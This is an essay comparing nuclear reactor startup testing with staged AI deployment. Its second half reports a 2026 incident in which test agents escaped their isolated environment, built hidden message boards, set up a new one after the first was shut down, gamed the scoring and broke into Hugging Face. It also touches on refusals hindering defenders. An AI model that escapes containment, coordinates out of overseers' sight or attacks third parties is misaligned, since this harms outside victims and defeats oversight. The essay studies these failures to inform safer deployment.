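At Olkiluoto 3, the vibration was in the surge line, which connects the main cooling circuit to the pressurizer, the tank that controls the circuit's pressure. Routamo (2023), in *STUK’s views on operating experiences from construction and commissioning phases of Olkiluoto*, described how the Finnish regulator shared the finding with other countries' regulators and followed their investigations. The test at Olkiluoto 3 led to modifications at every reactor of the same design, the EPR.

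Finland's Olkiluoto 3 reactor became critical on 21 December 2021 and joined the grid on 12 March 2022. On 30 March the regulator allowed testing at up to 60 percent power, according to POWER magazine's *Finnish Nuclear Plant Under Construction Since 2005 Faces Yet Another Delay* (2022). Testing stopped in April for repairs to the generator's cooling system and parts of the turbine, according to EPV, a shareholder in the plant's owner, TVO. In May, while the plant was apparently still stopped, staff found that material had come loose from plates that guide steam through the reheater. TVO postponed the start of regular production from September to December in *Olkiluoto 3 EPR's test production will continue in the end of July* (2022).

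The plant first ran at full power in late September. In October, inspectors found cracks a few centimetres long in the impellers (the spinning wheels) of all four feedwater pumps. A cracked impeller can keep pumping, so a test of flow or pressure might not reveal the cracks.

TVO resumed testing without waiting for stronger impellers. Its *Olkiluoto 3 EPR's test production to continue* (2022) set out a plan to restart on 27 December with two spare impellers and two cracked ones, keeping one of the pumps with a cracked impeller in reserve. The plant would run for about 11 days and then stop for around four weeks of inspection. This was a reasonable way to continue with a known fault, because the pumps are in the turbine hall, TVO judged them unimportant for nuclear safety, and it had decided in advance when to check the cracks again. Testing ended on 16 April 2023 after some 3,300 tests, according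 to World Nuclear News' *Finnish EPR enters regular electricity production* (2023).

At Vogtle 4, a motor fault appeared in one of the four coolant pumps on 6 October 2023. The replacement took about 85 days, according to Georgia Power's *Thirtieth Semi-annual Vogtle Construction Monitoring Report* (2024), even though the owners had bought a spare and studied a similar replacement in China. Crews then found pipe vibration similar to that already found at Unit 3 and other reactors of the same design. Unit 4 still went from first criticality to the end of power ascension testing in 72 days, compared with 145 for Unit 3, probably in large part because the crews had already dealt with the Unit 3 faults.

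Flamanville 3 went offline in February 2025, a few weeks after the regulator let it exceed 25 percent power. EDF worked on a cooling system, adjusted the bearings that guide the turbine's rotors, and reconnected the plant in April. EDF said that a first startup involves more than 1,500 safety criteria and may need several planned stops or unexpected adjustments (Nuclear Engineering International, 2025). It had scheduled full power for the middle of the year and reached it on 14 December.

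The startup of Watts Bar 2, in Tennessee, included pauses at 30, 50 and 75 percent power and more than 40 required tests. A transformer in its switchyard caught fire on 30 August 2016, and testing could not resume until the owner put a replacement into service on 26 September. Larson reports in *Watts Bar Unit 2 Nuclear Plant Completes Power Ascension Testing* that the reactor's own systems responded as designed. No test was designed to find a bad transformer, but running the plant put an electrical load on it.

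At these five reactors, most of the known reactor-side faults appeared before first criticality. Most faults found at higher power were in the turbine hall or the electrical equipment, which cannot run at full load until the reactor supplies steam. Power ascension therefore mainly uncovered faults that would cost money. The excess coolant flow at Flamanville 3 is an exception. There may be others, because owners and journalists report faults that delay a plant but rarely report small deviations in core measurements.

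Staff also found many of the faults without a failed acceptance criterion, either because they opened a machine and saw damage or because something broke while the plant was running. A programme that kept the tests but left out the inspections and the hours of operation between them would have missed a good share of these faults.

### Rare combinations

Three Mile Island 2, a pressurized-water reactor in Pennsylvania, entered commercial service on 30 December 1978. Its core partly melted 88 days later, on 28 March 1979.

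The reactor was at 97 percent power when its main feedwater pumps stopped. The turbine tripped, pressure in the cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened, as designed. The reactor scrammed within seconds, but the relief valve stuck open, and coolant escaped for more than two hours. The backup feedwater was also unavailable for the first eight minutes because someone had left two valves closed, probably after a routine test two days earlier.

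Startup testing revealed that the relief valve could stick open, but the owner's remedy misled the operators when it happened again the next year. The owner had added a control room light that showed only whether the valve's control was receiving power to open it. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed.

A startup programme is unlikely to reproduce several failures at once. Suppose two independent faults each occur in one out of 100 upsets, and a crew carries out ten deliberate upsets. The crew has an almost 10 percent chance of seeing the first fault, but only about a 0.1 percent chance of seeing both in the same upset. A few more tests would barely change the second figure, so engineers have to find dangerous combinations by analysis and by studying what has gone wrong at other plants.

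An earlier event at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor from the same manufacturer, had given warning of the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977, while Davis-Besse was still in its startup period, a relief valve stuck open. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, as those at Three Mile Island later did, but they noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes and the core was not damaged. The reactor was at 9 percent power. If it had run at that level for two weeks, its decay heat 20 minutes after shutdown would have been about 3 megawatts by the standard approximation, compared with about 36 at Three Mile Island after three months near full power. The low power protected the core, but it also made the event look minor. An engineer at the manufacturer recommended clearer instructions for operators in February 1978, but the company had not sent them out when the Three Mile Island accident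 happened.

### What operators do when nobody has announced a test

The Three Mile Island operators made the accident much worse by reducing the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. They were watching the water level in the pressurizer, which was high. A high level normally means that the whole circuit is full. But with a leak at the top of the pressurizer, the falling pressure let water elsewhere in the circuit boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. This raised the level while the reactor was losing coolant. The operators had learned in training to avoid filling the pressurizer completely, so they turned the pumps down.

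Startup tests give operators useful practice, but the crew knows which upset is coming and has studied the predicted response, and extra engineers are often present. At Three Mile Island, the upset came at four in the morning, more than 100 alarms went off, and the instruments seemed to show that the coolant system was full. Handling ten announced turbine trips correctly shows that a crew can follow a known procedure, but it is weaker evidence that the crew would recognise a situation its procedures do not describe.

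Even this seems optimistic, since operators kept the reactor running past the required shutdown point during Seabrook's natural circulation test. Repeated small mistakes can matter too. In spring 2023, TVO rated an error involving missing seals at Olkiluoto 3 as an anomaly on the international scale for nuclear events. The Finnish regulator said one missing seal was not a safety issue, but the error had recurred, according to World Nuclear News' *Faulty seals replaced in Olkiluoto EPR*.

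### Slow wear

Some damage takes longer to appear than startup testing lasts. Taishan 1 in China, the first EPR to operate, entered commercial service in 2018. In 2021, radiation levels rose in its main cooling circuit because the metal tubes around some of the fuel had failed. China's environment ministry estimated that about five of the more than 60,000 fuel rods were damaged. The operator shut the reactor down that July and restarted it in August 2022.

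The ministry called such damage normal and linked it to the manufacture, transport and loading of fuel. EDF, which owns 30 percent of the Taishan plant, seems to have taken the problem more seriously. It plans to restructure the core of Flamanville 3 with reinforced fuel after the reactor's first shutdown, at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, Nuclear Engineering International reported, citing the newspaper Ouest-France. The report linked the risk of leaks to disturbances in the neutron flux at the bottom of the reactor vessel. Reinforced fuel is only a precaution against ordinary defects if the ministry's explanation is complete. But if the design also wears the fuel, Taishan 1 could have passed every startup test and still developed the leaks that appeared in its second operating cycle.

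Watts Bar 2 had a less serious failure of the same general kind. In March 2017, about five months after it entered commercial service, part of its condenser failed, and the plant was out of service for more than four months. The condenser dated from the original construction in the 1970s. The steam dryer cracks at Quad Cities also took months to appear, though the higher power was a large part of the cause there.

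Startup tests are short, but engineers can partly make up for this by inspecting parts that wear and monitoring the coolant for signs of leaking fuel. After running continuously at full power for 180 days, Vogtle 3 stopped in January 2024 for maintenance on items that staff had identified since it entered service. During a stop like this, engineers can find problems that a three-month test programme could not reveal, provided that someone has decided what to look for.

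### When the test is the hazard

The feedwater pumps at Olkiluoto 3 are a mild example of damage done by testing. TVO concluded that the test programme had most likely cracked the impellers, because crews had run the pumps outside their normal range. The pumps might have lasted much longer in normal service. The crew learned that the impellers had little margin, but the plant lost a winter of production.

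Chernobyl 4, in Soviet Ukraine, had been running since December 1983 when its staff carried out an electrical safety test on 26 April 1986. Emergency diesel generators need some time to start after a reactor loses outside power, and the staff wanted to know whether the turbine, still spinning after its steam was cut off, could power the coolant pumps in the meantime. Earlier attempts in 1982, 1984 and 1985 had failed.

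The programme called for a thermal power of 700 to 1,000 megawatts. The grid controller delayed the test for about nine hours, and during preparations the power fell to about 30 megawatts. Operators withdrew control rods, stabilised the reactor at about 200 megawatts, or about 6 percent of full power, and then went ahead with the test.

That was a particularly bad power level for this design. In most Western reactors, boiling weakens the reaction. Chernobyl used graphite to slow the neutrons, and its water mainly absorbed them, so boiling strengthened the reaction. At higher power, the fuel's heating counteracted this effect, but at low power it did not, so a small rise in power could cause more boiling and a further rise. When the pumps slowed during the test, more water boiled.

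An operator then pressed the emergency shutdown button, but the control rods had a flaw. Each had graphite beneath the part that absorbed neutrons. When rods entered from the fully withdrawn position, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which strengthened the reaction there. Power surged within seconds, and explosions destroyed the reactor. Two workers died that night, and 28 people died of radiation sickness within months.

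At Vogtle 3 in July 2023, the coolant pumps also slowed because their voltage was falling, but the low flow triggered a shutdown that worked. A pump test that is routine at one reactor can therefore be extremely dangerous at another, so its hazard has to be analyzed for the particular design and power level.

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the IAEA, first blamed the Chernobyl accident mostly on the operators. Its 1992 report, INSAG-7, put much more weight on the reactor's design. The report still criticised the operators for departing from the test programme, but it found that no rule had banned running below 700 megawatts. It also found that the planners had treated the test largely as an electrical matter and had not given its effect on the reactor enough safety review.

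INSAG-7 also describes a startup test that had found the flaw in the control rods. In 1983, during low-power testing at the first startup of Ignalina, a Lithuanian plant with the same type of reactor, physicists measured the rise in reactivity as the rods went in. The designers told the other plants and promised changes, but the organisations that received the result let reactors keep running without a fix, and the designers had not made the changes at Chernobyl by 1986. The advisory group thought there had been a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

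The NRC's rule against running unanalysed tests covers the Chernobyl case. The test should have ended once power was outside the planned range, because the crew no longer had a valid prediction of what would happen. The rule works only if someone in the control room has the authority to stop a test and does not expect to be punished for delaying it until the next maintenance shutdown.

### What the record cannot settle

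Nobody knows how many accidents startup testing has prevented. Every commercial reactor goes through some version of it, so there is no untested group to compare with. Even a large benefit could fail to show up in accident statistics. Operators have started up more than 600 power reactors worldwide. Suppose testing halved the chance of a severe accident in a reactor's first year, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000. The expected number of these accidents across 600 reactors would fall from 0.3 to 0.15, and the most likely number in both cases would be zero.

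The number of faults caught in startup testing does not measure how good the tests were, because it also depends on how carelessly the builders worked. If testing finds few faults in a reactor, the construction may have been excellent or the testing weak. Vogtle 4's shorter startup is evidence that the crews learned from Unit 3, but it does not show how much safer either unit became.

Three Mile Island and Chernobyl show that a plant can enter service with serious weaknesses, but investigators study reactors that have had accidents far more closely than those that haven't. Other plants may have entered service with equally serious faults that never led to an accident because they never occurred together.

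Individual faults allow firmer conclusions. Pipes at Vogtle 3 vibrated because braces were missing, and the tests led the owner to fix the problem before the reactor had produced any significant heat. The repair removed a weakness in emergency equipment, but whether it prevented an accident depends on whether the reactor would ever have needed those pipes in an emergency.

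## Does AI risk depend on users or on the model?

A reactor crew that passes its tests at 50 percent power has learned something about 75 percent, because the same fuel, water and steel are at work at both levels. A company that opens an AI model to more people brings in new people each time, and the main objection to hold points for AI starts from that difference. It runs as follows:

1. A reactor's hazard grows with its power, which operators control and measure.
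2. Engineers can calculate how the reactor will behave at the next power level from how it behaved at the last.
3. Harm from an AI model comes from what people do with it.
4. People adapt to the limits that a company sets.
5. A good result at one stage of AI deployment is therefore poor evidence about the next stage.

Hatz cites several critics of nuclear comparisons who object that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of technology, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy. A power reactor is narrow too. It has one job, so its engineers can list most of the ways it might go wrong.

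### How predictable reactors really are

Reactor power is a good guide to hazard only in the range that engineers have analysed. Chernobyl 4 was more dangerous at low power than it would have been at the planned level. Results at one power level can also be a poor guide to the next, as with the steam dryer at Quad Cities.

But engineers could explain the Quad Cities failure afterwards with equations that work at other plants. AI developers have no such equations for how people behave. They can measure trends, but without a theory they can't predict where a trend will change.

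Reactor safety also depends on people, as the accident at Three Mile Island showed, but a plant's operators are a small, trained staff who are known to the owner and want the plant to run safely. Owners also prepare for people who want to cause harm, with guards, barriers and mock attacks. The nuclear industry doesn't use power ascension tests, such as a turbine trip at 50 percent power, to judge the risk of deliberate attack, so the objection looks strong wherever AI harm comes from attackers.

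### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The fullest argument that AI risk depends on how people use a model is *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

Their leading example is phishing, where a criminal's email tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or file. The email may contain only a reminder that a deadline is close and a request to open the attachment. The harmful part is the attachment, which is not part of the model's input. A developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails, which would also block legitimate uses such as marketing.

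They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons and disinformation. Someone trying to make a pathogen would mostly ask ordinary questions about synthetic biology, so a model could avoid helping only by refusing every bioengineering question. On disinformation, they cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A propagandist could have a truthful model summarise real news stories, then add misleading context by hand.

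If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, any model can be misused, so red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, can't usefully test whether misuse is possible. They would use it as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They would also have outsiders lead it, because a developer has a reason not to look very hard. If it finds a serious hacking ability, it may be unable to remove it, and would then be knowingly releasing a model that can do harm. They want most defences to be outside the model, as email scanners and lists of harmful links already are.

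The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is good evidence for their point about refusals. The safety restrictions of closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, hindered the company's staff when they tried to analyse the attack. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf said that it tried several models before switching to an open one that it could adapt and run itself, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. Platformer reported that the US government had made companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release, and that Hugging Face had to use Chinese models. A victim studying an attack sends a model much the same material as an attacker refining one, so a safeguard based only on the request blocks both.

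### Replies to the argument

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle which measures belong where.

A law teacher commenting on the essay at AI as Normal Technology pointed out that people can misuse planes and medicines too, yet governments regulate the properties of both so that they are safe in ordinary and slightly careless use. This is a good reply about accidents but a weaker one about misuse, because airlines rely on locked cockpit doors and passenger screening to stop hijackers, and would need them however well the plane flew.

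A better reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a model's abilities limit how much any user can gain from it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) raises the concern that models might let a non-expert make new biological weapons, and that such abilities might arise unexpectedly. Criminals could already write convincing emails, so a model that writes them adds little beyond speed, but a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software gives many people an ability that few had before. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay allows for this by asking developers to assess marginal risk, the extra harm that a model makes possible beyond existing tools. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much a given model adds, which someone has to measure for each kind of misuse.

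The phishing example also depends on the model seeing only one email. An agent, a model that works through a long series of steps with software tools, would have information about most of the plan if it researched the victim, wrote the message and built the fake website. Attackers can respond by splitting the work between accounts, but that takes effort and leaves traces. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think it is easier to identify a malicious account from hundreds of past requests than to judge one request as it arrives.

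### An attack that no user ordered

Narayanan and Kapoor said their argument was mainly about misuse. They thought it applied less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The attack on Hugging Face was a case of reward hacking by agents that OpenAI was testing.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a test found weaknesses in the company's internal systems, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, though no person had directed them to. The test, called ExploitGym, asked each agent to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not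 plan to release.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

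Many of the agents had tasks with no valid solution. OpenAI's technical report said that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks mentioned on the message board. Many agents had already worked out the hidden string by a forbidden route, but in the text they generated as they worked, they assumed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly meant to find out how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions online. On both accounts the agents gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

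Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects to accounts that describe the agents as a civilisation or a conspiracy. She argues that words such as "wanting" bring in assumptions about sentience and distract from OpenAI's failures. Her objection is useful for thinking about hold points, which can only change what people do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

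| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's technical report describes |
|---|---|
| 12 and 13 May | During training, agents begin leaving notes for one another in a shared software service |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the same activity; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
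| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board by a different method |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 and 20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it to the attack |

These dates weaken the claim that one stage is poor evidence about the next. A clean result in May might have meant little, but agents left notes for one another that month, and that was strong evidence about July. Failures at a small scale are better evidence about later stages than successes are, because a company needs to see a dangerous behaviour only once to know that it is possible. That evidence helps only if someone acts on it. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not understand the significance of the message board, much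 as reactor owners failed to act on the control rod flaw found at Ignalina.

The new message board of 8 July also shows that agents adapt, as people do. After OpenAI closed one route, agents had another within a day of the tests resuming. The company thinks that earlier training had rewarded such improvised communication. A reactor's coolant doesn't look for a way round a closed valve, so this part of the objection is stronger than its proponents usually make it.

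### The system around the model

*AI Safety* (2026), a paper on building assurance into AI systems, distinguishes model-level failures, which lie in how a model interprets and pursues a goal, from system-level failures, which lie in the surrounding software, infrastructure, permissions and oversight. The July incident involved both, since the models had learned to cheat and the environment did not contain them.

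After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The test is the best evidence on how much a model's surroundings matter. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of the public version of ChatGPT, even though the model and its users were the same. Risk therefore also depends on the system around the model, which is what an AI company controls most directly.

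The hundredfold figure should be treated with some caution. OpenAI measured it itself, using a test designed in hindsight, and "can drop" suggests that the improvement varied. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the investigation, notes that it did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. Even at a hundredth of the rate, there would be as many incidents if the company ran a hundred times as many agents.

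Operators set a reactor's automatic shutdown to trigger at its lowest power setting for the first startup. OpenAI did roughly the reverse and reduced its protections for the test. It had a good reason, since a test with every filter on measures the filters as well as the model. Reactor crews also switch off some safety systems for tests, but they do so at low power. OpenAI's agents had nearly all of their ability from the start of the test, so the company had to rely on the isolation of the test environment.

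### What could play the part of reactor power

Reactor power works as the basis for hold points because operators can set, measure and lower it. Six quantities might serve the same purpose in AI deployment.

| Quantity | Can the company set it? | Can the company measure it? | Can the company reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Yes, by capping accounts | Accounts exactly, people roughly | Yes, quickly |
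| Kinds of user | Partly, by checking identity and purpose | Identity fairly well, intentions badly | Yes, though removed users keep what they obtained |
| Capabilities exposed | Partly, through training and filters | Tests show only what testers managed to draw out | Partly, with some loss of legitimate uses |
| Tools and autonomy | Yes, through permissions and limits on time and computing | Permissions exactly, actual reach only by monitoring | Yes |
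| Strength of safeguards | Yes | By attacking them, though the result goes out of date | It can strengthen weak ones, with more false alarms |
| Permanence | Once, by publishing the weights | Yes | No |

The number of users is the easiest thing to control and the most tempting substitute for reactor power, but limiting it would not have helped in July, when the agents had no outside users. The number matters more for faults that repeat. Participants in the workshop described in *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) contrasted one bad driver with a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all make the same unsafe choice. Even then, a company that counts accounts may not know how many people it serves, because a single business account can run an app with thousands of users.

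AI companies already restrict who can use some models. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic judged the hacking abilities of its model Mythos Preview too dangerous for public release and gave access to about 50 industry partners so that they could strengthen their defences, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. Anthropic was worried about the model's abilities but responded by choosing its users, so the case is hard to fit into either side of the users-or-model argument. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that restricting access to keep out bad actors concentrates power in a few companies and leaves wider cyber infrastructure undefended. Holding a reactor at 50 percent power costs its owner money, but it does not make the neighbours less able to protect themselves.

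Capabilities are harder to hold at a chosen level. *Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what models can do, describes controls on the training data, on the model's weights and internal representations, and on its inputs, outputs and actions in use. Each fails in a different way, so the paper recommends combining them. It leaves two problems open. The same knowledge often has good and bad uses, and a model may combine harmless pieces of knowledge into something harmful.

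Measurement is also difficult. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that developers and users discover capabilities after deployment, and that prompts, tools and working methods all change a model's behaviour. When a business builds on another company's model, the supplier may also update the model after the business has tested it, as if a fuel supplier could change the contents of a reactor core without telling the plant.

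Tools and autonomy are the closest equivalents to reactor power. A company can add one tool at a time, limit how long an agent runs and cap the computing it uses. There is also some evidence that the hazard rises as such limits are raised. OpenAI gave its agents different amounts of reasoning effort, measured in tokens (the small chunks of text that a model generates), and agents with more were more likely to take part in the message board. A company could raise the limit on reasoning effort in steps and check for forbidden behaviour at each one, although there is no guarantee that the behaviour would increase smoothly.

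An agent's permissions may not match what it can do. OpenAI gave these agents neither open internet access nor a way to communicate with one another, and they obtained both. Reactor crews face a similar problem, which is one reason they map the neutrons in the core as well as reading the control rod positions. A company that used autonomy as its measure of power would likewise need an independent record of what its agents had done.

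The strength of safeguards changes even when the company leaves them alone. The security blog Educated Guesswork describes the guardrails on models that companies host themselves as modestly effective, in a continuing arms race between attack and defence. Unlike a pump, which will probably pass the same flow test a year later unless it has worn, a filter that stopped every known attack last year may fail this year because somebody found a new one.

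Publishing a model's weights makes its release permanent in one step. Other people then decide who uses the model, with what tools and behind what safeguards, so the company also loses control of most of the other factors that affect risk. A reactor's first criticality is somewhat similar, because nobody can make the fuel fresh again. Opponents at Shoreham objected to low-power testing partly for that reason. But Shoreham's owner could still shut the reactor down and look after its fuel, while a company has no similar control over published weights.

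Ranking stages by any one of these quantities can mislead. The July tests would rank at the bottom by audience size but near the top by autonomy and missing safeguards. A description of a stage therefore has to cover all of these quantities, which does not always happen. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not secretly pursue its own aims. Reviewers could not tell whether the argument covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails. They also lacked details of which teams would use the model, and for what. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a later change is a step up in risk.

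Fully describing a narrow deployment stage would also give a general-purpose model something like a context of use. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, such as the roads and weather a self-driving car will meet, while work on the most advanced models usually looks at dangers that are not tied to any application. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in treating claims about the safety of software as meaningless outside the context in which the software operates. It also suggests that many safety-critical jobs should go to simpler models, which is probably good advice for a hospital choosing software but less useful to a company that sells one model for every purpose.

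### Which harms the objection covers

The objection is stronger for some harms than for others. Centre for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* lists three categories of risk from an expert consensus report: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. For staged deployment, malfunctions are worth dividing into accidents, in which a model makes a mistake while doing what someone asked, and cases in which an agent exceeds its authority.

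For misuse, the objection that risk depends on users largely holds. If fifty vetted partners cause no harm, the company has learned mostly about those fifty. An attacker may stay away until access is wide, or behave well until then. Failures are still informative, because testers do find methods of attack that would also work for criminals. A narrow stage can also give defenders time, even if it doesn't predict what happens at wider release. Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview to repair flaws before other people had a model that could find them.

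Accidental harm depends on users, but most of them aren't trying to defeat the safeguards. If a model gives wrong answers to 2 percent of medical questions from early users, its error rate will probably be similar for later users who ask similar questions. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that studying models makes sense where people rely too much on flawed legal or medical advice, and they cite an investigation that found high rates of wrong answers to election questions in most models. But the harm from a mistake can change between stages. The workshop participants gave the example of a robot that spills water in a laboratory and then in the home of a person who needs assistance. Similarly, a doctor may check an answer that a frightened patient would not, so the error rate among doctors is a poor guide to the harm among patients.

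**Agents that exceed their authority.** The objection mostly fails here, because the harm doesn't come from what users do. The company chooses the tools, the safeguards, the limits on effort and the scoring rules. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that in the July test, an agent that could not solve a task received the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports this finding, relaying an article in Fortune. The same article placed the attack on Hugging Face among more than 100 incidents of its kind. If that count is right, companies may have enough cases to start estimating which settings make such behaviour more common.

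Vetting users gives little protection against this harm. Hugging Face was not a user of the model or even the agents' main target. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* describes it as a shortcut that might hold information about the test. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argue that policymakers should consider loss of control, not just misuse, when they assess Mythos Preview. If they are right, limiting the model to fifty trustworthy partners addresses only part of the danger. Partners can still give an agent an impossible task and too much time, as OpenAI did.

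Prediction remains a problem because results for one version of a model may not hold for the next, even with the same tools and safeguards. OpenAI reports that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the main model. A reactor core also changes as its fuel burns, but engineers can calculate most of that change in advance.

**Diffuse social harm.** Some harms build up from millions of ordinary uses, none of which breaks a rule. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that anyone can now doubt a realistic photograph because it might be AI-generated, and that everyone has to adjust. Job losses and market concentration belong here too. The objection's conclusion holds, but for a reason other than misuse. A stage small enough to be cautious is too small to produce the harm, so a company could pass every test and learn nothing about it.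 Rollback would not help much, since people would already have changed how they work or what they trust, and competitors would offer similar models.

Narayanan and Kapoor's later work, as a review at Jotwell explains, separates the invention of a technology from its conversion into useful products and its diffusion through society. A company's stages control the first two fairly well and diffusion hardly at all. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025) similarly argues that technical measures alone cannot prevent mass surveillance or stronger authoritarian governments. Nuclear power raises similar questions, such as whether a country should depend on reactors at all. Startup tests cannot answer these questions, which, like the evacuation dispute at Seabrook, are for governments and courts to settle.

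## What a small deployment can show about a larger one

Some harms from AI appear only once a system has millions of users. Others can arise with any single user, and for these a company can calculate how much evidence of safety an early stage with no observed harm provides. The simplest calculation assumes that users are independent of one another and equally likely to be involved in harm. Neither assumption is true of AI users, but the calculation gives a baseline for judging how much the complications matter.

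### The chance of at least one harmful event

Let p be the chance that one user's access leads to a harmful event during some period. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − p, and the chance that all N users get through without one is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one harmful event is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

and the expected number of events is p × N. The table takes p to be one in a million.

| Users | Chance of at least one event | Expected events |
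|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 percent | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1 percent | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 63 percent | 1 |
| 100 million | Almost certain | 100 |

If a model has a failure that affects one user in a million, a company that deploys it to 1,000 users has a 99.9 percent chance of seeing no failures. It would also see none if the model were perfectly safe, so a clean record at this size does little to distinguish the two cases. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about queries, noting that a model with one harmful output per million queries produces one a day on average if it answers a million queries a day.

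Reactor crews are in a better position than AI developers because most of their tests produce a measurement even when nothing goes wrong, whereas observing no failures in a small AI deployment gives only an upper limit on the failure rate.

### What a count of zero can rule out

To find that limit, suppose that n users have caused no harmful events. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean record 5 percent of the time satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and since ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small,

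p ≈ 3/n

If 10,000 users cause no harmful events, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At that rate, 10 million users would cause 3,000 events. More generally, if a company sees no harmful events at one stage and then multiplies its users by k, it has ruled out only rates that would cause more than about 3 × k events at the larger stage. To be confident of no more than one expected event among 10 million users, it would need 30 million users without an event, which is more users than the launch would reach.

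Drug safety researchers use the rule routinely. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, planned to include 1,250 patients because that number seemed feasible within two years. If none of them had liver problems, the researchers could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. This limit is an upper bound, not an estimate of the true rate, which may be much lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that when a side effect is first reported after the trials, regulators have companies use the rule to label how common it is, which can make rare effects look much more common than they are. A company expanding an AI deployment would make the same mistake if it read "up to 3,000 events" as a forecast.

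### How much depends on confidence beforehand

The company might reply that it never expected harm and that the quiet stage supports this. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much confidence such an argument can justify, using self-driving vehicles as an example. An assessor first states P, the probability that the system has no dangerous fault. The method assumes nothing else about how often a faulty system would fail, and uses the failure rate that gives the most pessimistic answer.

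After a period without mishaps, the chance of getting through a further period k times as long is at least the lowest value of

[P + (1 − P) × x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P) × x]

where x is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first period. The worst case is a moderately faulty system, because a very faulty one would probably have failed already, and a barely faulty one will probably survive the next period too. With P at 82 percent and k at 1, the lowest value is 95 percent, at an x of just under a half.

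| Next period, as a multiple of all past use | P needed for 95 percent confidence of no mishap |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 percent |
| 1 | 82 percent |
| 5 | 92 percent |
| 100 | 95 percent |

In the last row, the assessor must be 95 percent confident before the quiet period to be 95 percent confident after it, so the period adds almost nothing. Going from 10,000 users to 10 million is a 1,000-fold increase. Growing in smaller steps makes the evidence from each stage more informative about the next.

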